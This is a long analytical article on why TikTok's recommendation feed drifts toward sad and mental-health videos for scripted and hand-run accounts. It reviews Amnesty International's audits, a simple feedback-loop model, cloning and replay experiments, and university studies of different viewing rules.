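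Even so, all three feeds changed in under 21 minutes, compared with four to five hours for the automated accounts. The researcher running the three accounts by hand was following a rule, not a mood, and two simpler differences are enough to explain the speed.

One difference is that the scripts could read only descriptions and hashtags, while a person also notices a sad song, a crying face or a caption on the screen. In the hand-coded sample, only 71 of the 147 potentially harmful videos contained a listed term. An account on the broad script would have skipped the other 76, each time signaling a lack of interest to the system. It would also have rewatched 44 of the 393 irrelevant videos because they contained a listed term.

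The other is repeated viewing. The scripts watched a matching video twice, and the researcher sometimes watched it three times.

To estimate roughly how much these differences could matter, suppose every video lasts 20 seconds, a skip takes 1.5 seconds, and the videos that reviewers classed as "potentially harmful" stand in for sad ones. The broad script then spends an average of about 20 seconds on a sad video and 6 on any other, a lingering ratio of about 3.5. A researcher who recognises every sad video and watches it two or three times spends 40 to 60 seconds on it and 1.5 on any other. That ratio is 27 to 40, roughly ten times as high. The real durations will have differed, but the gap would remain large under any reasonable assumptions.

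A person judged what the videos on the manual accounts were about, whereas the automated counts missed any sad video without a listed term. This probably explains part of the gap between 72% and 40 to 55%. With one manual account per country, the differences between the three manual accounts could easily be luck, given how widely the automated accounts varied.

### How much weight the figures can bear

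Amnesty International considered 40 accounts too few for any statistical test and only described the differences between groups. That was more cautious than necessary for the main contrast, between US accounts on the broad and general scripts. Mental-health videos made up at least 20% of the broad accounts' feeds, and the highest overall share given for a general account is 4%. If the script made no difference, the five broad accounts would have a 1 in 252 chance of filling the top five places among those ten. The sample is too small for finer questions, such as whether the mixed accounts really received fewer sad videos than the general ones, or whether Kenya differs from the US.

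A more serious problem is that the audit used the same terms to steer the accounts and to measure the result. An account that rewatches videos with certain hashtags will probably get more videos with those hashtags, whatever the videos contain, and this would be counted as a rise in mental-health content. The main protection against that error is the hand-coded sample, in which reviewers judged the content itself and also found a large increase.

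The suspended accounts weaken the Kenyan results in particular. TikTok may have disabled them because of the VPN. If it disabled the accounts that looked most automated, the 11 that remained are not a random sample of the original 20. The audit also covered only English-language content, although many young people in Kenya watch videos in other languages too. Amnesty International suspects that harmful posts might be more common in those languages, because earlier reports found that TikTok puts less effort into moderating non-English content.

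Amnesty International's report compares its percentages with the 13% figure from Molly Russell's inquest. That comparison should be set aside because the 13% figure covers only posts she saved, shared or liked, not everything Instagram showed her.

### TikTok's reply

In October 2023, before publication, TikTok disputed several claims about data collection and advertising, most of them from a companion report on privacy, but none of the audit's figures. TikTok said it has systems to limit videos that may be fine occasionally but a problem when seen repeatedly, and that these already cover misery, hopelessness and sadness. If those systems were running that summer, the audit measured what got past them. Amnesty International found no sign that unrelated videos broke up the sad ones enough to reduce the risk, and saw repeated peaks of sad videos in the same feeds. The audit can't show how much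 higher those peaks would have been without the limits.

Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People’s Mental Health* (2025) argues that the feed "clearly picks up on a person's emotional state", but TikTok rejects the idea that it is "somehow aware of and utilizes a user's emotional state". The 2023 audit doesn't support the claim that the feed detects emotion, because the automated accounts had no emotional state to detect. It doesn't clear TikTok either, because a system that predicts only watch time can still fill a feed with despairing videos.

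In its 2024 risk assessment under the European Union's Digital Services Act, as quoted by Amnesty International, TikTok accepted that content within the rules may cause harm when concentrated, by "inadvertently reinforcing a negative personal experience for some viewers". TikTok again pointed to its efforts to avoid runs of similar videos, and Amnesty replied that those measures were already in place during its 2023 audit. TikTok did not comment before publication on *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty's follow-up in France, which built on the same method.

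## How can a feed drift when nothing about the user changes?

A feed can drift even when the viewer doesn't change, because the app estimates the viewer's interests from how they watch videos that the app picked. This can happen to the nurse with a professional interest in illness and grief, for example.

### One turn of the loop

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a ranking cycle much like TikTok's on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The server scores several million videos against the user's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the user has responded to before, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone.

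The watch times that come back change the embedding, and the server scores later candidates against the new version. For an account with a fixed rule, the loop runs like this:

1. The first batches contain a few sad videos, as almost any new feed does.
2. The account stays on them longer than on other videos.
3. The app raises its estimate that the account will watch sad videos.
4. More sad videos score highly enough to reach the next batch.
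5. The account watches them by the same rule as before. Because there are more of them, they take up more of its total watch time.
6. The estimate rises again.

A recommender system can update quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, that keeps training while people use it. The system tracks which embeddings have changed and copies only those to the servers that rank videos, at intervals of minutes. ByteDance has used the design in BytePlus Recommend, its recommendation product, but this doesn't establish that the For You feed works the same way.

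Liu and colleagues wanted fast updates because a person's interests can change from one minute to the next, which makes recent behaviour the best guide to them. A script's interests never change, but a system designed to follow changing interests may respond to a rise in time spent watching sad videos in much the same way whether the viewer or the feed changed.

### A small model with a constant viewer

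A few lines of arithmetic show how far this can go. The model below is an illustration, not TikTok's formula. Let *s* be the share of sad videos in a batch, *r* the lingering ratio and *b* the base rate, set here at 5%. The share of watch time that goes to sad videos is

*w* = *rs* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*s*).

The top of the fraction is the time spent on sad videos, counted in units of the time spent on any other video. The bottom is the total time in the same units. Half of the next batch follows the estimate, for which the model simply uses *w*. The other half comes from general supply, the mix of videos that the app would show anyone:

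next *s* = 0.5*w* + 0.5*b*.

Suppose the account spends 32 seconds on each sad video and 7 on any other, the times that Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, gave some of their scripted accounts. Then *r* is 32/7, or about 4.6. In the first 100 videos, 5 are sad and take up 160 seconds, while the other 95 take up 665. Sad videos therefore get 160 of 825 seconds, or 19.4%. Half of that is 9.7%, and half the base rate is 2.5%, so the next batch is 12.2% sad. The same steps give the later rows:

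| Batch | Sad share shown (*s*) | Seconds on sad videos, per 100 videos | Seconds on other videos, per 100 videos | Sad share of watch time (*w*) | Next share (0.5*w* + 2.5%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 160 | 665 | 19.4% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 390 | 615 | 38.8% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 701 | 547 | 56.2% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 979 | 486 | 66.8% | 35.9% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 1,149 | 449 | 71.9% | 38.5% |
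| 6 | 38.5% | 1,231 | 431 | 74.1% | 39.5% |

The share settles at about 40%, eight times the base rate, while *r* stays at 32/7 throughout. The account treats sad videos exactly the same way in the sixth batch as in the first.

If the account watches every video for 7 seconds, *r* is 1. Sad videos get 35 of 700 seconds, or 5%, and the next batch is again 5% sad. If it spends 7 seconds on each sad video and 32 on each of the others, *r* is 7/32. Sad videos get 35 of 3,075 seconds, the next batch is 3.1% sad, and the share settles just under 3%. Kaplan and colleagues found a change in the same direction on TikTok, where skipping videos on a topic reduced its share of the feed.

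General supply keeps the model's feed from becoming entirely sad. Because it makes up half of every batch, even an account that watched only sad videos could not push their share above 52.5%. Without general supply, the next share would equal *w*, so each batch would multiply the odds of a sad video by *r*, and the share would rise from 5% to 19, 52, 83, 96 and 99%.

TikTok does mix in unrelated videos, but the one-half share is invented and is too high for some real feeds. To reach kentucky_96's 93%, TikTok would have to choose more than nine in ten videos based on the estimate.

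The final share also depends on the lingering ratio, though not in proportion to it:

| Lingering ratio (*r*) | Share at which the feed settles |
|---:|---:|
| 7/32 | 3% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 32/7 | 40% |
| 20 | 50% |

A viewer who watches sad videos 1.5 times as long as other videos ends up with a feed that is 9% sad, which they might never notice. If they watch sad videos three times as long, almost a third of the feed is sad. Most of the effect comes from modest differences in attention, which could last for years in someone whose mood is steady.

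Above a ratio of about 5, lingering longer mainly makes the feed change faster. Amnesty International's automated accounts had a ratio of roughly 3.5, and its hand-run accounts had a ratio of perhaps 30. In the model, the sad share after one update is 10% at a ratio of 3.5 and 33% at a ratio of 30. The final shares are closer, at 35% and 51%. This fits the much faster change Amnesty saw in its hand-run accounts.

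The model's main weakness is its use of *w* as the estimate. Real systems predict how long an account will watch each video, and a good prediction accounts for how many such videos the account has already seen. If the predictions were accurate from the start, the feed would go straight to its final mix. A gradual rise could then just mean that the system is still learning a new account's preferences, or it could mean that the system is treating the effects of its own recommendations as the user's taste. Both can happen when the viewer doesn't change, and auditors who see only the feed can't easily tell them apart.

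### Simulated users with fixed and changing tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied algorithmic confounding, which occurs when a system learns from people's behaviour without allowing for what it had recommended to them. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. They noted that mood makes real preferences fluctuate, but assumed the effect was small and left it out. The users' behaviour still became more alike, and more so when the system retrained repeatedly on data shaped by its own recommendations. The users did not get more value from what they chose.

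The size of this effect depends on how one measures it. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that Chaney and colleagues compared pairs of users whom the system currently considered similar, so the pairs changed whenever the system retrained. Slightly different definitions gave very different results. In some of the simulations in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), feedback did not make users more alike and may even have made them less so. The evidence therefore doesn't show that every loop narrows what people see, but the work of Chaney and colleagues does support the claim that behaviour can change a good deal while preferences stay the same.

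*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* precisely distinguishes a changed feed from a changed user. It writes the user's interest as μ and calls it "degenerate" if its distance from its starting point, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, eventually passes every limit. A scripted account's interest never changes, so this distance is always zero, however sad the feed becomes. By this definition, the selection of videos shown to kentucky_96 narrowed without the account's interest degenerating.

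The paper also simulates a user whose interests change. Five recommender systems each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Clicking an item slightly raised the user's interest in it, and ignoring it lowered that interest. With four of the systems, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. The fifth system picked items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, though much more slowly.

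Random recommendations affect the two loops differently. If the small model above drew every video from general supply, its feed would stay at 5% sad, because the estimate would have no influence. In the paper, random recommendations did not fully protect the simulated user, whose interests changed in response to whatever came up. The paper's best remedies were continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of new items, so that no single item comes up indefinitely. Mixing in general supply is a form of exploration that directly limits the estimate loop, but it may only slow a change in the person.

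### How little it can take to start a loop

An experiment on the Chinese platform suggests that a single video can cause a lasting change. In spring 2022, the platform tried to reduce late-night use with short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, it slightly raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared for each user. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

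Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It had rarely shown them celebrity videos, so they had few chances to reveal that interest. The clip gave them a chance, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. Similarly, an account's tendency to linger on sad videos can go undetected until the general supply happens to include one, which may partly explain why feeds drift at such different times under identical scripts.

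The size of the effect is a reason for some caution. About 18% of the treated users received a clip, versus 2% of the others. If the clips caused the whole increase, each extra recipient's late-night use must have risen by about 90% of the average user's, which is a lot for a video under 30 seconds long. The users were also real people, whose taste for celebrities may have grown along with the recommendations.

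### The same drift with games and food

If the estimate loop depends only on watching some videos differently from others, it should work for subjects that have nothing to do with mood, and it did for the gaming and food accounts run by Baumann and colleagues. On average, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to the food accounts were about food. Each group provides a rough base rate for the other's subject. Food made up between 0.6% and 3.6% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and gaming made up between 0.6% and 10.2% of the food accounts' feeds. Every account's share of its own subject was far above the other group's range for that subject.

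A statistical test for sudden changes put the start of the rise at about 66 videos for the gaming accounts and 140 for the food accounts, on average. The gaming rise may have started sooner because the general supply contained more gaming. On average, gaming took up 3.2% of the food feeds, while food took up 1.7% of the gaming feeds. In the small model, a higher base rate makes the rise start sooner but hardly changes the final share. With a ratio of 32/7, base rates of 3.2% and 1.7% lead to final shares of 39% and 37%. A difference in supply could explain the earlier start, but the gap between 67% and 52% probably has another cause. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be easier for TikTok to classify.

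In the gaming accounts' feeds, a gaming video came next 68% of the time after another gaming video and 67% of the time after anything else. The previous video made almost no difference, as one would expect if the estimate had settled and the app was adding gaming videos at a steady rate. The food feeds were less settled, since a food video came next 56% of the time after another food video and 50% of the time after anything else.

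Because these accounts gave likes and follows as well, the results can't show how much drift watch time would have caused on its own.

### Why the subject matters

A fixed rule can also produce very different feeds for different subjects. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, researchers ran 68 accounts in the US in late 2025 and early 2026. Of these, 32 began with a divisive topic alone, eight for each of four topics. They then watched, liked and bookmarked any video that matched their topic and their assigned side of the argument, or that was about cooking. Their feeds contained these totals:

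| Topic | Videos about the topic in 15 days |
|---|---:|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Competition from cooking may explain part of this. Suppose the small model has two subjects, A and B, and the account lingers equally on both. When the feed has settled, the share of A satisfies

*s*ₐ = 0.5*rs*ₐ / *D* + 0.5*b*ₐ,

where *D* = 1 + (*r* − 1) × (the combined share of A and B). The equation for B has the same *r* and the same *D*, so the two final shares must be in the same proportion as the two base rates. Take a subject with a base rate of 0.1%. On its own, with a ratio of 32/7, it would eventually fill 36% of the feed. If the account lingers just as long on cooking, with a base rate of 5%, cooking ends up at about 40% and the rarer subject at less than 1%.

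This would explain why vaccines and climate change nearly disappeared, and why Amnesty International's mixed accounts did not drift. It also means that regularly lingering on sad videos may have little effect on someone's feed if they linger just as long on football videos and those are much more common.

The model fits the results for US politics less well. In the model, the final mix of videos doesn't depend on how an account started, but on TikTok it seemed to. Politics stayed ahead of cooking only in accounts that had begun with politics alone. In accounts that had begun with both, watching another 25 political videos after the third day made little difference. TikTok's system may give lasting weight to early behaviour, which the model leaves out. TikTok may also treat some subjects differently, and the researchers saw signs that it suppressed topics associated with misinformation. If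 it also treats sad videos differently, results for gaming, food or politics would be an unreliable guide to how fast a feed turns sad.

The audit also recorded sudden changes that no user caused. In the accounts that began with politics alone, relevant videos usually made up as much as 80% of the feed. That share fell to about 20% towards the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered. The researchers interpret these dips as TikTok testing other subjects. The accounts followed the same rule throughout, so even an abrupt change in a feed is poor evidence that the person watching has changed.

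### Can an app recognise sadness?

The model treats "sad videos" as one category, but TikTok's system may not. For *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed a program to learn by trial and error which actions steer a feed towards a chosen topic and sentiment. Full training would have required thousands of videos for each test, so on the live app the program followed a fixed rule, liking any video that a classifier labelled as matching the target and skipping the rest. A control account scrolled through 200 videos without liking any.

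Liking videos on a particular topic clearly changed the feed. After about 100 videos, the account that liked videos about pets had received three times as many of them as the control, and the account that liked sports had received twice as many. Both feeds kept up these rates for another 50 videos after the program stopped liking anything. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no clear difference. Liking videos that were both sad and about a particular topic, such as cats or the weather, brought 1.5 to 2 times as many of them as the control received. Sad videos about mental health were twice as common as in the control when the liking stopped, and three times as common by the end of the run.

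Le and colleagues conclude that TikTok probably personalises by topic more than by sentiment. Each test used only one account, so chance could explain some of the differences. In a hand-checked sample, the classifier was right about sentiment 78% of the time and about whether a video concerned mental health 81% of the time, so poor recognition of sadness probably doesn't explain the differences.

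The idea also fits kentucky_96's detour through videos about relationships. The Journal's instructions to its bot described the interest as "sadness", but TikTok's system may have picked up separate subjects from the bot's watch time, such as heartbreak, grief and mental illness, each with its own supply of videos. A viewer who lingers on sad videos about lost pets could then get a feed full of pet videos, only some of them sad, while one who lingers on videos about depression could get a feed that is almost entirely sad.

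## Can the system's estimate be read without feeding it more behaviour?

Researchers normally scroll through a scripted account's feed to see what TikTok will recommend to it, but scrolling changes the recommendations. Kaplan and colleagues point out that an account that skips everything while researchers count cooking videos will receive fewer of them as the count goes on, while an account that watches them will receive more. Copies of one cooking account that skipped cooking videos received about half as many of them over the next 200 videos as copies that watched them. The 93% reported for kentucky_96 has the same problem because the bot was still lingering on sad videos during the count. The figure therefore combines TikTok's earlier estimate with the effect of that additional viewing.

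TikTok gives users short explanations of why it recommended a video, but they are a poor guide to the system's estimate. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which many explanations were generic, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. Others mentioned comments the account had never posted.

### Cloning and fetching

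Cloning means giving a new account the watch history of an existing one. Researchers record which videos the first account received and how long it spent on each, then give TikTok the same record for the new account. If this works, TikTok's estimates of the two accounts should be about the same. Researchers can then make several clones, treat each one differently and compare the effects.

Fetching means collecting an account's next recommendations, a few at a time, without sending back any watch or skip signal, so the system has no new behaviour to update its estimate with. The result shows what the system favours at one moment. It doesn't predict the next 200 videos a person would see, because that person's reactions to the first few would change the rest.

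Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had already used shared histories on YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's browsing history. One then continued with that person's history, while the others followed simple rules, such as always choosing the top recommendation. Identical histories still don't produce identical recommendations, because the system's choices are partly random, so the researchers repeated most of their comparisons. For the same reason, a clone on TikTok should receive a similar mix of videos to the original, not the same videos.

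Kaplan and colleagues tested cloning and fetching together. One account watched the cooking videos that came up in its For You feed and skipped everything else. The researchers copied its history to four new accounts, set up three fresh accounts for comparison and fetched 200 recommendations for each of the eight accounts. All four clones received considerably more cooking videos than the fresh accounts. The researchers could not distinguish the clones from each other or from the original using 99% confidence intervals.

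A test of this size would miss small differences. If cooking made up 40% of a sample of 200 videos, the 99% interval would run from about 31% to 49%, so a clone could be several percentage points off without anyone noticing. The test also covered only one account and one harmless subject. But the clones' feeds differed from those of the fresh accounts even though the clones had never played a video, so a record of viewing alone was enough for TikTok to personalise them.

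### Three more accounts run by hand

Two of the Northeastern University researchers behind that test, Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski, helped Amnesty International apply the technique to sad videos in *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole*. The study began with an ordinary audit. In July and August 2025, Amnesty International set up three accounts in France, two registered as 13-year-old girls and one as a 13-year-old boy. A researcher ran them by hand for three to four hours, in hour-long sessions on different days, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest.

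All three accounts received videos about sadness or disillusionment in the first five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video in all three feeds was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive.

Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three had received some within three hours. In the third or fourth hour, both girls' accounts also received videos that stated or alluded to methods. None of the videos appeared to come from mental-health professionals or support organisations. Amnesty International saw no sign that TikTok was breaking up clusters of sad videos, although the company says it does.

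The feeds shifted about as fast as those of the hand-run accounts in Amnesty International's 2023 audit, all of which had changed within 21 minutes. This suggests little had improved in two years, although the countries were different and the French report describes the feeds without giving exact counts. There were also no hand-run comparison accounts, and the researcher sent new signals throughout.

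### Replaying one account's history

The second part of the study removed those new signals. The researchers downloaded the watch history of one hand-run account and used the gap between the start of each video and the next to work out how long the account had watched it. They then had new accounts replay the first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos, watching each for as long as the original account had.

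The researchers replayed each of these five portions on two new accounts. They played only harmless videos on two more accounts as a baseline, for a total of 12. After each replay, they waited 30 minutes for TikTok to update its estimate, then fetched at least 201 recommendations per account. They analysed 402 for each portion, combining the two accounts. Reviewers classified the videos by hand and did not count a video as sad if they disagreed about it.

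The share of sad recommendations rose as the replayed history included more sad videos. Amnesty International gives exact figures for two of the histories. The table adds the ratio of output to input, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the 402 recommendations, and the result the small model described earlier would give with its original settings.

| Sad share of replayed history | Sad share of recommendations | Output divided by input | 95% interval for recommendations | Small model's result |
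|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.9% | Almost 13% | About 2.7 | 10–17% | 12.0% |
| 7.6% | 16% | About 2.1 | 13–20% | 16.2% |

Amnesty International (2025) said in a press statement that TikTok's system "more than doubled the share" of sad or depressive content. This compares the share in the recommendations with the share in the replayed history, and is not a change observed in a feed over time.

### Would the loop keep growing?

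When the ratio is above 1, the share of sad videos can grow. Suppose an account has watched 200 videos, 4.9% of them sad, and keeps following the same rule. If 13% of its next 200 videos are sad, about 9% of its whole history is now sad. That history should lead to a higher share of sad recommendations than the first one did, and so on. Growth stops when the ratio falls to 1, because the recommendations then contain the same share of sad videos as the history. If the ratio were below 1, the share would shrink.

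The ratio is not always above 1, because a recommender system can also steer users away from their history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that, on YouTube, bots with a heavily partisan history watched less partisan videos when they followed the recommendations than when they continued with the real person's choices.

The fall from 2.7 to 2.1 is expected if the loop slows as the feed fills, and the small model slows in the same way. The model's close match with the two results is partly luck, because its settings are invented, but it shows that an ordinary estimate loop could produce numbers like these.

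Two points from one account's history are too few to show where growth would stop, or even that the ratio falls. The two intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference between 13% and 16%. The gap between output and input is also about 8 percentage points in both cases, and it would have to shrink to zero for the feed to settle. The evidence that both ratios exceed 1 is stronger than the evidence that the ratio falls, because each interval lies entirely above its input. But the intervals treat 402 videos from two accounts as independent, and earlier audits found large differences between accounts with identical scripts.

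A high ratio could also arise without personalisation. If 13% of everybody's recommendations were sad, an account whose history was 4.9% sad would have a ratio of 2.7 even if TikTok ignored that history. The baseline accounts are meant to rule this out, but Amnesty International plots the baseline result on a graph without stating the figure. The rise across the replayed portions is therefore better evidence of personalisation than either ratio alone.

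The experiment also can't separate the effect of a larger share of sad videos on that rise from the effect of a longer history. Each longer portion contained all the videos in the shorter ones, so both increased together. Replaying histories of equal length with different shares of sad videos would separate the two effects.

Popularity alone is unlikely to explain why TikTok recommended sad videos to these accounts. Those videos had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones, though the difference in likes was not statistically significant.

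When the accounts watched videos about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, TikTok recommended more of them, but the effect was weaker than for sad videos. TikTok may have had fewer of these videos to recommend because it removes some of them, or it may have restricted their distribution. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A feed that has become sad may therefore not move on to self-harm content at the same rate.

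### One turn of the loop, without a viewer

The replay is the cleanest evidence so far that the estimate can make a feed sadder. Cloning sets *x*, the behaviour on record, and fetching reads *d*, the videos TikTok chooses in response, without anyone deciding what to watch in between. Even if the researcher's mood had affected the original account's watch times, the new accounts received those times as a fixed list, so no change in anyone's mood could affect the recommendations while the researchers collected them.

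This test isolates one pass through the estimate loop. It doesn't show the loop repeating, because the researchers never let the new accounts respond to what they had fetched. The hand-run accounts do show the loop repeating, though with less control over the cause, so the two tests together make a stronger case than either alone.

The input shares, however, count videos rather than watch time. A sad video counted as watched only if the original account had spent more than 1.75 times its length on it, so sad videos could take up much more than 4.9% of the account's watch time. The ratio of 2.7 may largely be due to the system giving weight to long viewing times, as the small model does, so it is not evidence that TikTok favours sad videos because they are sad.

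### Why were the replayed feeds less bleak?

The highest share of potentially harmful recommendations in the automated test was 21.4%, counting depressive and self-harm videos together. The hand-run feeds were much bleaker, with sad and depressive videos making up as much as half of them after 15 to 20 minutes. Comparing the automated result with the description of those feeds as "almost exclusively" mental health would overstate the difference, because that category includes videos that are not sad.

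Some videos in the original history were no longer available when the researchers replayed it, perhaps because their creators or TikTok had removed them, and this probably explains part of the remaining gap. If TikTok had removed the most harmful ones, the clones would have missed some of the clearest signals in the original history. Amnesty International also suggests that a real user's phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did.

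TikTok did not register all the replayed viewing. When the researchers downloaded the new accounts' histories, 10–15% of the replayed videos were missing. For example, only 355 of an intended 393 videos appeared. The researchers counted only the videos in the downloads, so the missing ones do not directly distort the input shares, but the new accounts were less exact copies than intended.

The same problem may have gone unnoticed in other audits. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website in January and February 2025 and found that watching a video influenced recommendations more than liking it or following its creator, whereas the 2022 result had put following first. But when they requested the accounts' data from TikTok, they found signs that the system had ignored some of the likes and follows, which may partly explain why watching came first. An audit that relies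 on watch time avoids that problem, but researchers still need to check which views TikTok has recorded.

European regulators have since tested the feed with much greater resources. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*, published on 6 November 2026, says the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators used internal company documents and analysed about 20,000 videos. One official said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm.

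Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, writes that the Commission's findings closely match those of Amnesty International, where she is a researcher. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still challenge the evidence before a final decision. The Commission is keeping its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating its tests.

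## What happens when the account stops lingering on sad videos?

If a feed turns sad because of the system's estimate, changing the script alone should turn it back. Results from Amnesty International's narrowing accounts suggested this in 2023, but the accounts stopped lingering and started skipping at the same time, so it was unclear which change mattered. Two university experiments published in May 2026 tested different viewing rules more carefully.

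### Three ways of watching

Jamie and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 30 new US accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026. Each account made two searches on the first day. Half of the accounts used search phrases that expressed depression and loneliness, and the other half used requests for help or advice. All the accounts watched seven results from each search for 10 to 15 seconds apiece, then scrolled through 40 videos in the For You feed. They scrolled through another 40 on each of the next six days without searching again.

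A language model used a screenshot and the accompanying text to judge whether each video was about mental health. This usually took about five seconds, so every video played for roughly seven seconds before the account could react. "Engaged" accounts then watched mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped everything else. "Avoidant" accounts did the opposite, and "passive" accounts watched every video for about the same time. Five accounts used each combination of search and viewing rule, and none of them liked a video or followed anyone.

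Mental-health videos made up these shares of what the accounts saw over the week:

| Viewing rule | Seconds on a mental-health video | Seconds on any other video | Share after distress searches | Share after help-seeking searches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engaged | 32 | 7 | 45% | 45% |
| Passive | 6–8 | 6–8 | 20% | 16% |
| Avoidant | 7 | 32 | 13% | 11% |

The viewing rule strongly affected how much mental-health content appeared, while the type of search had very little effect. This is strong evidence for the estimate loop, because accounts that had made the same searches ended the week with very different feeds, and the only planned difference between them was how long they stayed on certain videos.

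The passive accounts also help with the question that Amnesty International's narrowing accounts left open. They neither lingered on mental-health videos nor skipped them faster than other videos. The share of these videos in their feeds was already less than half that of the engaged accounts, and active avoidance lowered it only a little further. Not lingering therefore probably matters more than skipping. But apart from the search results on the first day, the passive and avoidant accounts had never lingered on sad videos, so their feeds may not show what happens when an account stops lingering.

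### Did asking for help make the feed safer?

Jamie and colleagues found that the searches affected the mix of mental-health videos more than the amount. Engaged accounts that had asked for help received more potentially supportive videos, such as professional advice and coping strategies, than potentially harmful ones. The reverse was true for engaged accounts that had expressed distress. The most common potentially harmful videos dismissed real distress with forced cheerfulness or encouraged people to diagnose themselves, while those about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common.

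The evidence about the mix is weaker than the evidence about the amount. In the paper's summary table, potentially harmful content averages 22.5% of all the videos that engaged accounts saw, but 42.4% of those in the For You feed. These rates should be almost equal, because only about 14 of the 294 videos each account saw were search results. Accounts that had expressed distress received more harmful content than those that had asked for help when all videos are counted (27% against 18%), but about the same when only the For You feed is counted (42% against 43%).

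The higher rate of harmful videos, 42%, is hard to believe. Only about 45% of the engaged accounts' videos concerned mental health, so that rate would mean almost none were supportive. The overall mental-health share doesn't have this problem and is safer to use.

Accounts that avoided mental-health content were still shown potentially harmful videos. Under every viewing rule, nearly every session included at least one within 40 videos. Such videos need not be common for this to happen. If only 10% of videos were labeled potentially harmful, a run of 40 would include at least one about 98.5% of the time.

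### Does a single search leave a lasting trace?

Even the avoidant accounts still received some mental-health videos at the end of the week. Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search leaves "a lasting footprint". This is plausible because TikTok's *Control your scroll*, a leaflet for users, lists searches among the things that shape a feed, and each account had also spent about three minutes watching the search results.

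However, all 30 accounts made searches, so the audit has no base rate for accounts that made none. The remaining videos may be what TikTok shows any new account.

Some of them may not have been about mental health either. The researchers compared the language model's labels with a person's on a random sample of 100 videos. The model found every mental-health video, but only 63% of the videos it labelled as mental-health content were actually about mental health. This could mean that it labelled 19 videos and was right about 12. It would then have wrongly labelled 7 of the 88 other videos, or 8%. If it labelled more than 19, the error rate was higher. At a rate of 8%, the model would label 8% of the videos in a feed as mental-health content even if none of them were.

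If *t* is the true share, the share that the model reports is about *t* + 0.08(1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives a rough correction:

| Viewing rule | Reported share | Corrected share | Small model with a 10% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engaged | 45% | 41% | 44% |
| Passive | 16–20% | 9–13% | 10% |
| Avoidant | 11–13% | 3–5% | 6% |

The correction removes more than half of what the avoidant accounts seemed to receive, but hardly changes the result for the engaged accounts. The last column shows the shares that the small model described earlier settles at with these watch times and a base rate of 10% instead of 5%. The model doesn't include a search, yet its results are close to all three corrected shares. An ordinary base rate of around 10% could therefore explain the whole pattern without any lasting trace of the search. This doesn't rule out a trace, because 10% is just the value that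 fits the passive accounts. Five more accounts that had never searched would have given a much clearer answer.

Jamie and colleagues also report that the share of mental-health videos shown to the passive and avoidant accounts dropped sharply on the second day. The drop may partly reflect how the videos were counted. On the first day, between 31% and 36% of each group's videos were sensitive. If that count included the 14 search results, they alone could account for 26% of the day's 54 videos. Only about 7 to 14% of the For You feed would then have been sensitive on the first day, close to the 8 to 12% that the avoidant accounts received later in the week.

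### Skipping and pressing "Not Interested"

In March and April 2025, Kaplan and colleagues tested what happens when an account with an established interest changes its behaviour. They used cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics, none of which is a sad subject, so the results may not carry over to videos about depression.

For each topic, one account searched for related videos and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, sports betting 44.5% of the betting account's, and fitness 38% of the fitness account's. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5%, and fitness and sports betting 1.5% each.

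In a pilot, the researchers made six clones of a cooking account. The clones then scrolled through 200 videos each, two for each of three scripts:

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking share of their feeds |
|---|---:|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

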